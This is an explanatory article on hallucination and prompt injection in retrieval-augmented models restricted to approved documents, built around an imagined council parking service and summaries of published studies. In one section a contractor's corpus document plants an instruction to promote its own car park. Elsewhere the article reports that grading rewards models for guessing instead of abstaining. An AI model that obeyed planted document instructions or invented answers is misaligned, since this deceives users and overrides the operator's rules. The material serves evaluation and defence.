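# Hallucination and prompt injection in language models restricted to a trusted corpus

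## What it means to restrict a model to a set of documents

Many organisations want a language model that answers questions only from a chosen set of documents, such as a hospital's guidelines or a law firm's files. A *trusted corpus* is the set of documents that the operator of such a service has approved as the only source for answers. If the corpus does not contain an answer, the service should tell the user so. The model can fail by making claims that the documents do not support or even contradict (*hallucination*), or by following text in a document or question instead of the operator's instructions (*prompt injection*).

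A language model writes one *token*, a word or piece of a word, at a time. Google DeepMind's *FACTS Grounding* (2024) estimates that 32,000 tokens come to roughly 20,000 words. At each step the model reads all the text before that point, called its *context*, and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software picks one token and adds it to the end of the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. The probabilities depend on the context and on the model's *weights*, which are numbers set in training. Developers run the model over a very large body of text and adjust the weights so that the token that really comes next gets a higher probability. Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, point out that this procedure can teach a model a good deal about the world but rewards text that is plausible in general, with no direct reward for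 keeping to a given document. Whatever facts the weights hold when training ends are the model's *parametric knowledge*, which does not change afterward.

An imaginary town council uses a language model to answer questions about residents' parking permits. A current document in the corpus gives the yearly fee as 40 pounds, but older web pages in the model's training data give it as 30. No document in the corpus mentions a discount for pensioners, though residents ask about one. The council also lets outside contractors, such as the firm that paints the parking bays, submit documents to the corpus.

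### From documents to an answer

The council could try to train the new fee into the weights. According to *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026), this requires access to the weights, which closed models do not offer, and further training degrades what the model could already do. The usual method is *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), in which software finds passages that match the question and places them in the context before the model answers. The term comes from Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, who connected a model of 400 million weights to a copy of Wikipedia.

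Before anyone asks a question, software splits each document into passages. Lewis and colleagues split Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each. Splitting at a fixed length is quick, but it can separate related information, so that "the fee is 40 pounds" may end up in one passage and "for permits starting after 1 April" in the next. Letting neighbouring passages overlap a little reduces this problem, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recommends it. An answer can also disappear altogether at this stage. A filter that removes very short passages, for example, would discard a one-line notice of a new parking fee. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a pipeline that discards passages shorter than about 20 tokens, and for that reason records whether the right answer is still there after the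 splitting.

The software then builds an index, which makes the passages searchable. A *sparse* index matches words. A *dense* index turns each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. When a resident asks what it costs to park outside her house, the software computes an embedding for her question and fetches the passages with the closest embeddings, typically a handful (Lewis and colleagues trained with five or ten). Dense search can connect her question to a passage headed "permit charges" even though the two share no words. Sparse search is more reliable for rare strings, such as a parking zone code. Because the two methods fail in different cases, Tang and colleagues call combining them a robust default.

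The first search retrieves a broad set of passages, and a second program, the reranker, often reorders them so that the most relevant come first. The software then combines the operator's instructions, the selected passages (ideally each with its source and date) and the question into a single input, which the model uses to generate an answer.

The model receives only the few passages that the search returns, not the whole corpus. If a user asks about a fee and the search misses the page that lists it, the model has *insufficient context*. "I cannot find this in the documents" is then the right reply given those passages, even though the corpus holds the answer. *Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage* (Kim, Pasini and Tonella, 2026) states that the model cannot compensate when the search does not return the relevant information. In a restricted service it should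 not try, because its only other source is its own weights.

In newer systems, the model decides whether to search, what terms to use, and when to stop. Tang and colleagues call this *agentic* RAG and stress that the stages stay the same while control over them moves to the model. One variant is plainly unsuitable for a restricted service. The software first prompts the model to judge whether it already has the answer, and searches only if the output is no. For the parking fee, the output might well be yes, and the model would then answer 30 pounds without searching the documents.

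### Three requirements

"Answer only from these documents" bundles together three demands, and a system can meet any one of them while failing another.

An answer has *support* if a reader could confirm every claim in it from the given passages alone. If the passages give the price of a permit but don't mention instalments, the answer "A permit costs 40 pounds a year, and you can pay in instalments" does not meet this requirement.

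*Abstention* means declining to answer when the passages do not contain the answer. If a user asks whether pensioners get a discount and the council's documents never mention one, the model should reply that the documents do not cover the point. "Pensioners pay half" would be an invention, and "there is no discount for pensioners" would also go beyond the documents, because a discount could exist without being mentioned in them.

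The *authority* requirement is that only the operator's instructions govern how the model behaves. A resident's question sets the subject, and a contractor's document may supply evidence, but neither may change the rules the model follows.

The operator also needs the model to answer whenever the passages contain an answer, because a model that refused every question would meet all three demands and be useless. Jacovi and colleagues include this requirement in FACTS Grounding, a test in which a model must answer a request from one supplied document. They disqualify evasive replies before checking whether the document supports the remaining ones. In one of their examples, the request is for the main reasons a company's revenue fell in the third quarter. The reply that the company "faced challenges" is faithful to the financial report but fails because it doesn't give those reasons.

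### Supported is not the same as true

A claim can be true or false whether or not a passage supports it. For example, if a contractor's leaflet in the council's corpus misprints the permit office's closing time as six o'clock instead of five, the leaflet supports a false claim.

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **Supported by the passages** | "A permit costs 40 pounds." | "The permit office closes at six." |
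| **Not supported by the passages** | "The permit office is opposite the station." (It is, but no passage mentions it.) | "Pensioners pay half." |

In this setting, both claims in the bottom row are hallucinations, including the true one. This is stricter than everyday usage, in which the word means a falsehood. The stricter definition is practical because neither a resident who reads the two sentences nor anyone at the council who has only the passages can tell which one is true. The error in the claim about closing time comes from the leaflet, not the model, so someone has to correct the leaflet.

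Jacovi and colleagues make the same distinction between accuracy relative to a given text and accuracy about the world. Their test requires a model to ignore outside knowledge, even when it conflicts with the document. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) scores the two kinds of accuracy separately, and models rank differently on them.

"Could confirm from the passages alone" is open to interpretation. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) sets out a more precise standard, called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). Let *s* be a statement and *P* the passages that the system supplies with it. The statement is attributable to *P* if an ordinary listener would, with a chosen level of confidence, agree that "According to *P*, *s*". The test applies to what the statement means in context. If a resident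 asks about the yearly fee and the system answers "40 pounds", the passages must support the claim that a resident's permit costs 40 pounds a year. Context includes the time of the statement, since the year meant by "the fee went up last year" depends on when the sentence is used.

Human judges apply the standard in two steps. They first read the answer without the source and decide whether they can tell what it claims. Rashkin and colleagues found this order crucial, because judges who can see the source tend to forgive a vague answer by filling in what is missing. The judges then read the source and decide whether it supports *all* of the information in the answer. The whole answer fails if any part is unsupported, if its wording is misleading, or if it omits important context or even slightly alters a detail.

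That makes AIS stricter than *faithfulness*, the score that developers often report, which Kim and colleagues define as the number of supported statements divided by the number of all statements. An answer with four correct statements about permits and one invented discount has a faithfulness of 0.8 but fails under AIS. The stricter standard seems right for a resident who is about to pay.

The standard is strict but allows inference. If a passage says that George Harrison was born in February 1943 and released his first solo album in November 1968, a judge may accept that he was 25 at the time. Rashkin and colleagues concede that some cases are hard. For example, adding up the running times of three films gives the length of *The Lord of the Rings* trilogy only for someone who already knows that those three films make up the trilogy. The council's service would meet such cases daily. A permit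 fee of 40 pounds does not support the claim that two permits cost 80, because many councils charge more for a second permit and the judges' instructions forbid assumptions beyond what the text conveys. A careful answer would therefore give only the price of one permit.

AIS does not assess whether the source is true, so an answer that repeats the misprinted closing time passes. Nor does it assess whether the source has the authority to give the model instructions. If a contractor's document contained an instruction to recommend the contractor's own car park, and also described that car park accurately, an answer that followed the instruction could be fully attributable. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, observe that this kind of attacker only needs to get a document into the corpus, without altering the model or the prompt that the user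 sees.

### The restriction is more text

Operators state these requirements as written instructions. One of the instructions in FACTS Grounding reads, "Answer the question using only the information provided in the context." *Query-Adaptive Semantic Chunking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives an example of an abstention instruction, in which OpenAI's GPT-5 is told to state that the answer cannot be determined if the context lacks sufficient information.

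What such a sentence does inside the model can be read off the formula for the next token. Lewis and colleagues wrote it for a question and a passage. With the operator's instructions added, it becomes:

P( yᵢ | s, z, x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁ ; θ )

This is the probability that the next token is yᵢ, given the instructions s, the passages z, the question x and the tokens already written, y₁ to yᵢ₋₁. The symbol θ stands for the model's weights. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens gives the probability of the whole answer. In the 2020 system, the model processed each passage separately, and the software averaged the results, giving more weight to passages that matched the question better. According to Tang and colleagues, the default today is to join the question and passages into one long prompt. They add in a footnote that once the evidence has been added, the rest is ordinary language modelling.

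The council's restriction therefore adds one sentence to s. It doesn't change θ, which still reflects whatever the model learned from the old web pages. The usual last step of a language model gives every token a probability above zero, so both "40" and "30", the old fee, can follow "A permit costs". The instruction and the passage make "40" more likely and "30" less likely, by a large margin in a good model, but they don't reduce the probability of "30" to zero.

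Lewis and colleagues measured both influences. They took 82 political offices that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018 and asked their system who held each one, using a Wikipedia index from one date or the other. With the 2016 index it named 70% of the 2016 office-holders correctly, and with the 2018 index it named 68% of the 2018 ones. When the index and question came from different years, accuracy fell to 12% for one pairing and 4% for the other. Swapping the documents thus changed most of the answers without any retraining. But on a standard set of search-engine questions, the system was also right 11.8% of the time when none of the retrieved passages contained the answer. Some of those answers may have come from clues in the passages, which Lewis and colleagues say can help. Others probably came from the weights, since the same model could complete a Hemingway title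 from its opening words without any documents. Lewis and colleagues counted the 11.8% as an advantage, which it is for an open quiz, but it would be a fault for the council. The figure also leaves out the wrong answers that arose in the same way. Nobody had told the model to abstain, and it was tiny by current standards, so the percentage is weak evidence about present systems.

The formula also has no term that ranks one text above another. The instructions, passages and question are all on the same side of the bar, and the model receives them as a single sequence of tokens. Chat systems insert markers to show where the operator's instructions end and other text begins, but the markers are tokens too. If a model gives more weight to the text after the operator's marker, that is because training shaped θ that way, and the strength of this tendency can vary with the wording. A sentence from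 a contractor's document in z can shift the probability of every token that follows, just as the council's own sentence in s can.

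## Why models answer when the documents are silent

A resident asks the council's service whether pensioners get a discount on parking permits. The search finds passages on permit charges, but none of them mentions pensioners. The operator has instructed the model to say so in such cases, but it may still answer "Pensioners pay half," even though nothing in the passages misled it.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces such invented answers to two stages in a model's development. Training on text produces some false answers even if the text contains no errors, and the tests developers later use to compare models reward guessing. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, refines the argument and adds an experiment.

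### Errors that come from training on text

The argument compares writing an answer with judging one. Take all the plausible replies to a question and divide them into valid replies and errors. "I don't know" counts as valid. Now imagine a test, called Is-It-Valid, in which half the items are valid replies, as common in the test as in the training text, and the other half are errors picked at random. Any language model can take this test. Software labels a reply valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and invalid otherwise. Kalai and colleagues prove that

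err ≥ 2 × errᵢᵢᵥ − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model writes an error, errᵢᵢᵥ is the share of test items it misclassifies, and |V| is the number of valid replies. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to the replies it labels valid and those replies' share of the training text.

The factor of two arises because errors make up only half the test. Each error accounts for 1/(2|E|) of the items, but a model that labels it valid would write it with a probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice as high. The model can also go wrong by rejecting valid replies. It gives each of these a probability of at most 1/|E|, so their total is at most |V|/|E|. A calibrated model gives all the replies it rejects the same total probability as they have in the training text, and the part of that total not assigned to valid replies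 goes to errors.

Suppose that a council's pensioner discount can be any whole percentage from 1 to 100, that texts about it always include a figure, and that the training data contains no clue to this council's figure. A model that spreads its probability evenly gives each figure 1/100, which is just under the threshold of 1/99, so it rejects every reply and gets half the test wrong. There are two valid replies, the right figure and "I don't know", and δ is zero. The bound is therefore 2 × 0.5 − 2/99, or about 0.98, and the model's actual error rate is 0.99. A model that always wrote "I don't know" would make no errors. This is consistent with the bound because δ would then be 1, since the model would put all its probability on a reply that never appears in the training text.

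The bound is high only where no pattern separates valid replies from errors. Models rarely misspell because spelling follows patterns, but no pattern predicts a birthday or one council's discount. For such arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues show that, after training on text alone, a model's error rate should be at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The idea goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of things seen once in a sample to estimate how much the sample had missed. The full theorem subtracts several small terms from this minimum. One of them, (35 + 6 ln N)/√N for N training examples, is 0.12 for a million examples and 0.005 for a billion. Kalai and colleagues mention town meeting notes as a likely source of facts that appear once, whereas the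 capitals of countries appear so often that models rarely get them wrong.

The count of one-off facts matters to the council only if the model answers from its weights. When the passages are silent, the model needs to detect that the fact is missing. It can learn to check whether a passage mentions a pensioner discount, so the count sets no minimum for failures to abstain. The general inequality does cover prompts that contain passages, but it implies errors only to the extent that the model cannot tell a supported reply from an unsupported one. Kalai and colleagues also define a hallucination as a plausible falsehood, so they would count a correct guess about the discount as valid even if no passage supports it.

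### Why guessing pays

The grading argument applies fully to document-restricted answering. After training a model on text, developers train it further, partly to reduce false answers, and judge the results by test scores. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose there is a 60% chance that pensioners pay half, because most councils in the training data offer that. Guessing that they do earns 0.6 points on average, while abstaining earns none. Guessing would still score better on average if the chance were 1%. Kalai and colleagues point out that this also holds for models with retrieval, since the grading rewards guessing whenever the search finds no clear answer.

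They propose writing a confidence target *t* into each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With a target of 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints 2, which is inconsistent with its own formula, and the *Nature* version has 3.) The guess about pensioners now has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so abstaining, which scores zero, is better. A guess beats abstaining only if its chance of being right is higher than *t*.

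| Confidence target | Points lost for a wrong answer | Average score of a guess with a 60% chance | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Guess |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | Guess |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

The council would need to change this scheme so that the grader checks answers against the passages rather than real-world facts. Otherwise, a model with a 90% chance of being right about pensioners clears the target of 0.75 and answers, even though the documents don't cover the question. If the grader checks against the passages, an invented discount has almost no chance of earning the point, so even a small penalty for wrong answers makes abstaining the better choice.

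Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten widely used tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit. This scoring affects rankings on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost all of them and gets more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini abstains often and makes far fewer errors, but o4-mini scores slightly higher on plain accuracy.

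In the experiment for *Nature*, Kalai and colleagues gave the same questions to four larger models from 2025: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They then added a check in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers fell from about 28% of questions to 9%, but its correct answers also fell, from 71% to 61%. The other three models lost correct answers too, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would drop the check. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the check improved every model's score. Without the check, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, worse than if they had replied "I don't know" to everything, even though each question stated how much credit abstaining would earn.

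These questions came without passages, so the experiment measures overconfidence about remembered facts. It also shows only that accuracy scores discourage a useful check. Kalai and colleagues argue, mainly from the incentives, that developers' pursuit of such scores leads deployed models to guess. It is harder to establish how much of the guessing this explains.

### What passages do to abstention

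*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that models abstained less once they had passages to read, even though a model can check passages for a mention of the subject it is asked about, such as pensioners.

They call a context sufficient for a question if some plausible answer follows from the information in it. A passage stating that concession card holders pay half is insufficient for the pensioner question. Adding a passage stating that every pensioner in the town receives a concession card makes the context sufficient, because the answer follows from the two together. Passages that are inconclusive or contradict each other count as insufficient. The AIS standard applies to a finished answer, but sufficiency depends only on the question and the passages, so software can test for it before the model writes anything. Like AIS, it doesn't require the source to be true.

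Joren and colleagues wanted to label contexts as sufficient or insufficient in bulk, so they tested automatic raters on 115 examples they had labelled by hand. They made the examples hard by including many insufficient contexts that named the person or thing in the question without answering it. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given written instructions and one worked example, agreed with the human labels in 93% of cases. Searching the context for the known correct answer gave the right label in 81%. They then used Gemini to label contexts from three public test sets. In Musique, whose questions require combining two to four facts, Gemini labelled 55.4% of the contexts insufficient.

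Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions when given no passages and on 52% when given passages. Gemini 1.5 Pro's abstention rate fell from 100% to 18.6%, and GPT-4o's from 34.4% to 31.2%. Part of this drop is desirable, because many of the passages contained the answer. But when the passages were insufficient, the models tended to give wrong answers more often than they abstained, especially if the question required several facts.

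Joren and colleagues suggest that the mere presence of text in the context may raise a model's confidence. Ha, Kim and colleagues (2026) offer some support in *MEMGUARD*, a study of assistants that write notes on past conversations and retrieve them later. In about two thirds of the cases where the assistant answered although the conversation held no answer, loosely grounded notes had made the question look answerable. Almost all the errors (97.7%) began when the software wrote claims into its notes that the conversation didn't support. A council that fills its corpus with machine-written summaries could have the same problem, though Ha and colleagues did not test document collections.

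The leading models in the 2024 study also gave correct answers to 35–62% of the questions whose passages were insufficient. Some of these answers came from knowledge stored in the models' weights, some from filling a gap between facts in the passages, and some from luck. A random guess at a yes-or-no question, such as whether pensioners get a discount, is right half the time. Joren and colleagues count such correct answers as successes because their setting lets a model combine the passages with its own knowledge, but under the council's rules most of them are hallucinations.

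Joren and colleagues fitted a logistic regression (a weighted sum turned into a probability) to predict wrong answers from the sufficiency label and the model's own estimate of its chance of being right. The service abstains when the predicted risk passes a threshold that the operator can set. They decided against abstaining whenever the rater found the context insufficient, because that would discard the correct answers the model gives in those cases. For the same number of questions answered, their method raised the share of correct answers by up to 2–10% compared with using the model's confidence alone. The gain was above 10% for Google's small Gemma model on one test set and zero for the same model on Musique, where it got only 18.4% right overall.

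The objection to a hard rule doesn't apply to the council, because it doesn't want correct answers from outside the documents. Its system can abstain whenever the rater finds the passages insufficient. How well this works depends on the rater. On the 115 hard examples, Gemini wrongly rejected 6.5% of the sufficient contexts, and 6.5% of the contexts it accepted were insufficient. So a few residents would get no answer even though the passages contained one, and a few insufficient contexts would still reach the model.

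### Signs of missing evidence inside the model

The rater in that study was a second model reading the same text. Huq, Child and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Before Answering*, asked whether the answering model already computes the information a rater would need. As a model reads a prompt, each layer computes a hidden state, which is a list of numbers, for every token and passes it to the next layer. Huq and colleagues recorded the hidden state of the prompt's last token, before the model had written anything, and fitted a logistic regression to predict from it whether the documents held one answer, no answer or conflicting answers.

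One test was designed so that models could not answer from memory. It started with 2,391 questions from three public sets, and the names in the questions and documents were replaced with invented ones. Each question came in three versions, each with five documents. One version included the document with the answer, one had only related documents without the answer, and one had two documents that disagreed. With no documents, the models scored between 24% and 36%, where chance is 33%.

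Huq and colleagues instructed the 16 open models, which ranged from 90 million to 32 billion weights, to report missing or conflicting evidence, and most scored near chance. The smaller models usually answered regardless of the instruction, while the larger ones that followed it often also refused questions that the documents did answer. A probe, which is a classifier applied to a model's hidden states, reached 69–91% accuracy. The gap was largest for Qwen3.5-9B, which scored at most 34% under the four instructions, while the probe identified the right category from its hidden states 91% of the time. The signal was usually strongest in the middle layers. Altering the hidden state there also changed what the model wrote next, which suggests that the model uses this information to some degree.

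The results are more mixed for the models that did best when instructed. The figures below give the share of cases each method classified correctly, with results averaged across the four instructions.

| Model | Silent documents: instruction | Silent documents: probe | Answerable questions: instruction | Answerable questions: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 94% | 93% | 66% | 69% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 66% | 87% | 73% | 85% |
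| OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct | 97% | 93% | 41% | 86% |

Given a plain instruction, two of the three models were slightly better than the probe at recognising when the documents did not contain the answer. But one of them, OLMo, also failed on more than half of the questions it could have answered. If a council used OLMo this way, the model would rarely invent a discount, but it would often fail to tell residents the price of a permit. For gpt-oss-20b, the probe's main advantage was in detecting documents that contradict each other.

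Some of the gap between instruction and probe may come from the scoring. Huq and colleagues searched each reply for set phrases of refusal and cut most models off after 64 tokens, so they could have missed refusals worded differently. The probe also had the advantage of training on examples built the same way as the test. A classifier trained on the words of the question and documents scored only 36%, so the probe was not simply picking up on vocabulary. To use such a probe, an operator would need labelled examples from its own documents and access to the model's internal numbers, which rules out closed models.

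If these results hold for larger models, then when a model invents a discount, its hidden state often contains the information that the documents don't mention one, but training has not firmly linked that information to abstaining. We would expect much the same from the grading argument.

### Is hallucination inevitable?

Better grading and detection would make invented answers rarer, but in 2024 Ziwei Xu and others argued that no language model could avoid them entirely. In *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), Mohsin, Umer and colleagues restate the argument as a short proof. They list all possible models as h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on, and all possible questions as s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. They then define the truth so that the correct answer to s₀ differs from h₀'s output, the correct answer to s₁ differs from h₁'s, and so on. Every model is therefore wrong about at least one question.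 Training a model further doesn't help, because the trained version is also on the list.

The proof defines the correct answers so that each model gets at least one wrong, even if the model abstains. If model h₇ answers question s₇ with "I don't know", the proof makes something else the correct answer and counts the abstention as a hallucination. The correct answer to the pensioner question can't be chosen this way, because the passages are fixed before the model answers. They contain nothing about pensioners, so abstaining is correct.

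Mohsin and colleagues also use problems that no program can solve in every case, such as whether a given program will ever stop running. Any model that has to answer yes or no must get infinitely many of these cases wrong. If it may also decline, it can answer the cases it can settle and leave the rest. Mohsin and colleagues accept that declining shows only that the model is incomplete.

Kalai and colleagues answer the claim that hallucination is inevitable with a counterexample, a system that combines a calculator with a database of questions and stored answers. The system answers "What is the chemical symbol for gold?" and sums such as 3 + 8, and outputs "I don't know" for everything else. It never hallucinates, provided that the stored answers are right. This is consistent with their own inequality because the system, like a model that always abstains, is badly calibrated as a model of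 ordinary text. They conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, meaning models that have completed their initial training on text but had no further training.

The reply refutes the claim in its general form, but the system it describes lacks most of what people want from a language model. The council could store 200 questions with answers that its staff have checked against the documents. A resident who typed "What does a resident's permit cost?" would get "40 pounds", but one who typed "how much to park outside mine" would get nothing unless staff had anticipated that wording. The system couldn't combine the two passages about concession cards, and staff would have to revise the entries whenever a document changed. Kalai and colleagues cite theoretical work by Kalavasis and others and by Kleinberg and Mullainathan that points to a similar trade-off. For broad classes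 of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data will either produce some invalid text or fail to produce the full range of valid text.

Letting software match a resident's wording to the nearest stored question would be an improvement, but it would make errors possible again because the match can be wrong. If the council had a stored entry on bus passes, the software might match the question about parking to it and return "Pensioners pay half", exactly as staff had approved it.

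## How remembered facts and misread passages enter an answer

A resident asks what a parking permit costs, and the search finds the current notice, which lists the fee as 40 pounds. The model has the information it needs, so it should answer. But it may say "30 pounds", the old fee from web pages in its training data, or it may misread the notice and give the price of a visitor's permit.

### When a passage contradicts what the model remembers

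A correct answer doesn't show whether the model used the passage or its memory. If the passage and the training data both give 40 pounds, the model could have taken the figure from either. Ju, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Faithfulness-QA*, point out that researchers can distinguish the two sources only when the passage contradicts the model's memory. Researchers therefore alter passages to create contradictions.

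Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, put more than 1,200 questions to six models, first without a document and then with one. They altered the answer in the document by varying amounts, multiplying drug doses, sports records and figures from the news by ten factors between 0.1 and 10, moving years by up to a century, and changing names and places slightly, significantly or comically. One question asked for the maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine, which is 30 mg for the use in question. Without a document, GPT-4o answered 20. It switched to 30 when the document gave 30 and to 45 when it gave 45, but it stayed at 20 when the document gave 3, 12 or 300. Across the test, the further a document's figure was from the model's own answer, the less often the model followed it. A model that remembers a fee of 30 pounds is therefore more likely to follow a notice that gives 40, because the two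 figures are close.

The table shows what four of the models did when only one of the two sources was right.

| Model | Passage right: followed passage | Passage right: kept own answer | Passage right: neither | Memory right: followed passage | Memory right: kept own answer | Memory right: neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 90.1% | 4.2% | 5.7% | 31.3% | 58.5% | 10.2% |
| GPT-4o | 90.3% | 4.1% | 5.6% | 60.8% | 32.7% | 6.5% |
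| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 86.0% | 7.4% | 6.6% | 49.0% | 38.8% | 12.2% |
| Llama-3 | 79.3% | 4.1% | 16.6% | 52.9% | 20.8% | 26.3% |

The first three columns describe the council's case, in which the notice is right and the remembered fee is wrong. Even the best models failed to give the printed answer about one time in ten. In less than half of those failures, the model gave its remembered answer instead. In the rest, its answer matched neither the text nor its memory. In one example from another part of the test, GPT-4o's remembered answer was 1975, the passage gave 1987, and the model answered 1977.

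The last three columns mean something different under the council's rules. Wu and colleagues wanted models to reject false passages, so Claude Opus came out best. For the council, the 58.5% of cases in which Claude Opus kept its own correct answer would all be hallucinations. The comparison is a little unfair to the model, because the standard prompt included an instruction to use the passage but no ban on outside knowledge. When Wu and colleagues did forbid outside knowledge, GPT-4 followed passages more often than when they invited it to use its own judgement.

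A model's confidence in its own answer also predicted whether it followed the passage. Wu and colleagues measured confidence as the average probability the model gave to the tokens of its answer when it had no document. For every 10 percentage points of extra confidence, the share of answers that followed the passage fell by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject. A model that has seen the old fee on only a few web pages should therefore be fairly likely to use the fee in the passage instead.

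A passage is less likely to override a fact that appears throughout a model's training data. For *FaithEval* (2024), Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues had a language model write several paragraphs of invented evidence for a wrong answer to each of about 1,000 school science questions. One such answer was that wood is magnetic. Models often reverted to common knowledge instead of keeping to the text, according to the summary of the results in *HalluLens* (2025). Ming and colleagues tested 18 models released up to September 2024 and found that larger ones were not reliably more faithful to the text.

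### The same conflict in newer models

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) ran a similar test on five newer models. It used 450 questions, mostly about films and other creative works, and put one false sentence before each, such as one naming the wrong director. In a second version, the model's own earlier answer came first, as a turn in the conversation, and the false sentence came next, as a new source that disagreed with it. The table gives the share of answers that followed the false sentence.

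| Model | Sentence alone | After the model's own answer | After its own answer, best-known third of subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 94.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 43.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 53.8% |

The drop in the second version matters for a service that holds conversations. Suppose the first search misses the notice and the model answers 30 pounds from its weights. The resident asks again, and this time the search finds the notice. The model's context then contains both the notice and its earlier answer, and most of these models were less likely to change an answer they had already given.

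An explicit restriction had the largest effect. On 100 of the questions, Jeripity Venkata told the models to answer only from the document and not from prior knowledge. All five then followed the false sentence almost every time. The paper's summary reports 100% for each model, but a note elsewhere reports at least 91% for every subgroup. When told to use their own knowledge instead, with the same sentence present, the Claude, GPT and Gemini models followed it in 6–12% of cases, Llama in 51% and DeepSeek in 71%.

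If these figures carried over to the council, a plain instruction would nearly solve the problem of the old fee. They may not, because they come from a single-author preprint, each context was one sentence long, and nobody tested the restriction in the conversations where models resisted most. The questions also had stable answers, whereas permit fees change. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) describes experiments in which models' resistance to their context was best predicted by whether a fact changes over time or is in dispute, and less well by popularity. Jeripity Venkata found no such effect when using the number of edits to a subject's database entry as a stand-in for change, but an entry on a film may attract many edits while its director stays the same. The obscurity of a small council's fee should make the model more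 likely to follow the context, but it may still resist because the fee changes.

Older studies disagreed about how often models ignore a passage that contradicts what they learned in training. When Longpre and others swapped names in passages in 2021, models ignored the passage about 47% of the time. Xie and others later used fluent passages written to support the false answer, and models followed about 96% of them. Jeripity Venkata plausibly attributes the difference to swapped names, which often leave clues that something is wrong. Ju and colleagues, whose software makes such swaps automatically, give an example in which replacing "Chicago" produces "Amritsar, Illinois". A real fee notice contains no such clue, so tests with swapped names probably overstate how often a model would reject the notice.

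### How the two sources meet inside the model

Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, tried to trace these failures to particular parts of a model. Each layer has two kinds of component. *Attention heads* collect information from earlier tokens, including those in the passages. A *feed-forward network* then processes the hidden state of one token at a time, and earlier research suggests that these networks store much of what a model learned in training. Both add their output to the hidden state x that arrives from the layer below:

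x′ = x + (sum of the attention heads' outputs)

x″ = x′ + FFN(x′)

The final probabilities depend on the sum of all these contributions. After "A permit costs", some heads may carry over "40" from the notice while a feed-forward network raises the probability of "30". Sun and colleagues call heads that tend to reproduce the tokens they attend to *copying heads*. On their account, a hallucination occurs when feed-forward networks in the later layers add too much and either the copying heads contribute too little or the model loses what they contributed.

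One study examined Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023, using answers that people had labelled as hallucinated or not. It used one score to estimate how much the model drew on the context and another to estimate how much it drew on remembered knowledge. The context score takes the 10% of context tokens to which an attention head attends most, averages their hidden states, and measures how similar the average is to the hidden state of the token being written. The knowledge score measures how much a feed-forward network changes the token probabilities computed from the hidden state. For 1,006 of the model's 1,024 heads, the average context score was higher in supported answers than in hallucinated ones. The knowledge scores of the later layers were higher in hallucinated answers.

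These are correlations, and the first is hard to interpret. The context score measures how closely the output resembles the text that a head attended to, so an invented sentence will tend to score low whatever caused it. Sun and colleagues also checked whether the model had missed the relevant text or had attended to it without using it. They took hallucinated answers and asked GPT-4o whether the span that received the most attention was the one that exposed the error. It was in 77.5% of cases, so the model had usually attended to the right text and still written something else.

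To test for causation, the researchers replaced the attention patterns of the 32 strongest copying heads with random noise and, separately, multiplied the output of five late feed-forward networks by ten. For comparison, they did the same to other heads in the same layers and to feed-forward networks in neighbouring layers. They then measured how much each change lowered the probability the model assigned to supported answers. Changing the suspected components lowered it significantly more than changing the others.

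This supports part of the causal claim. The model needs its copying heads to write a supported answer, and a tenfold increase in the output of certain feed-forward networks can prevent one. But that increase is far outside normal operation, and the test used supported answers, which can become less probable without the remembered fact taking their place. Sun and colleagues did not show that the same imbalance causes hallucinations when no one interferes with the model.

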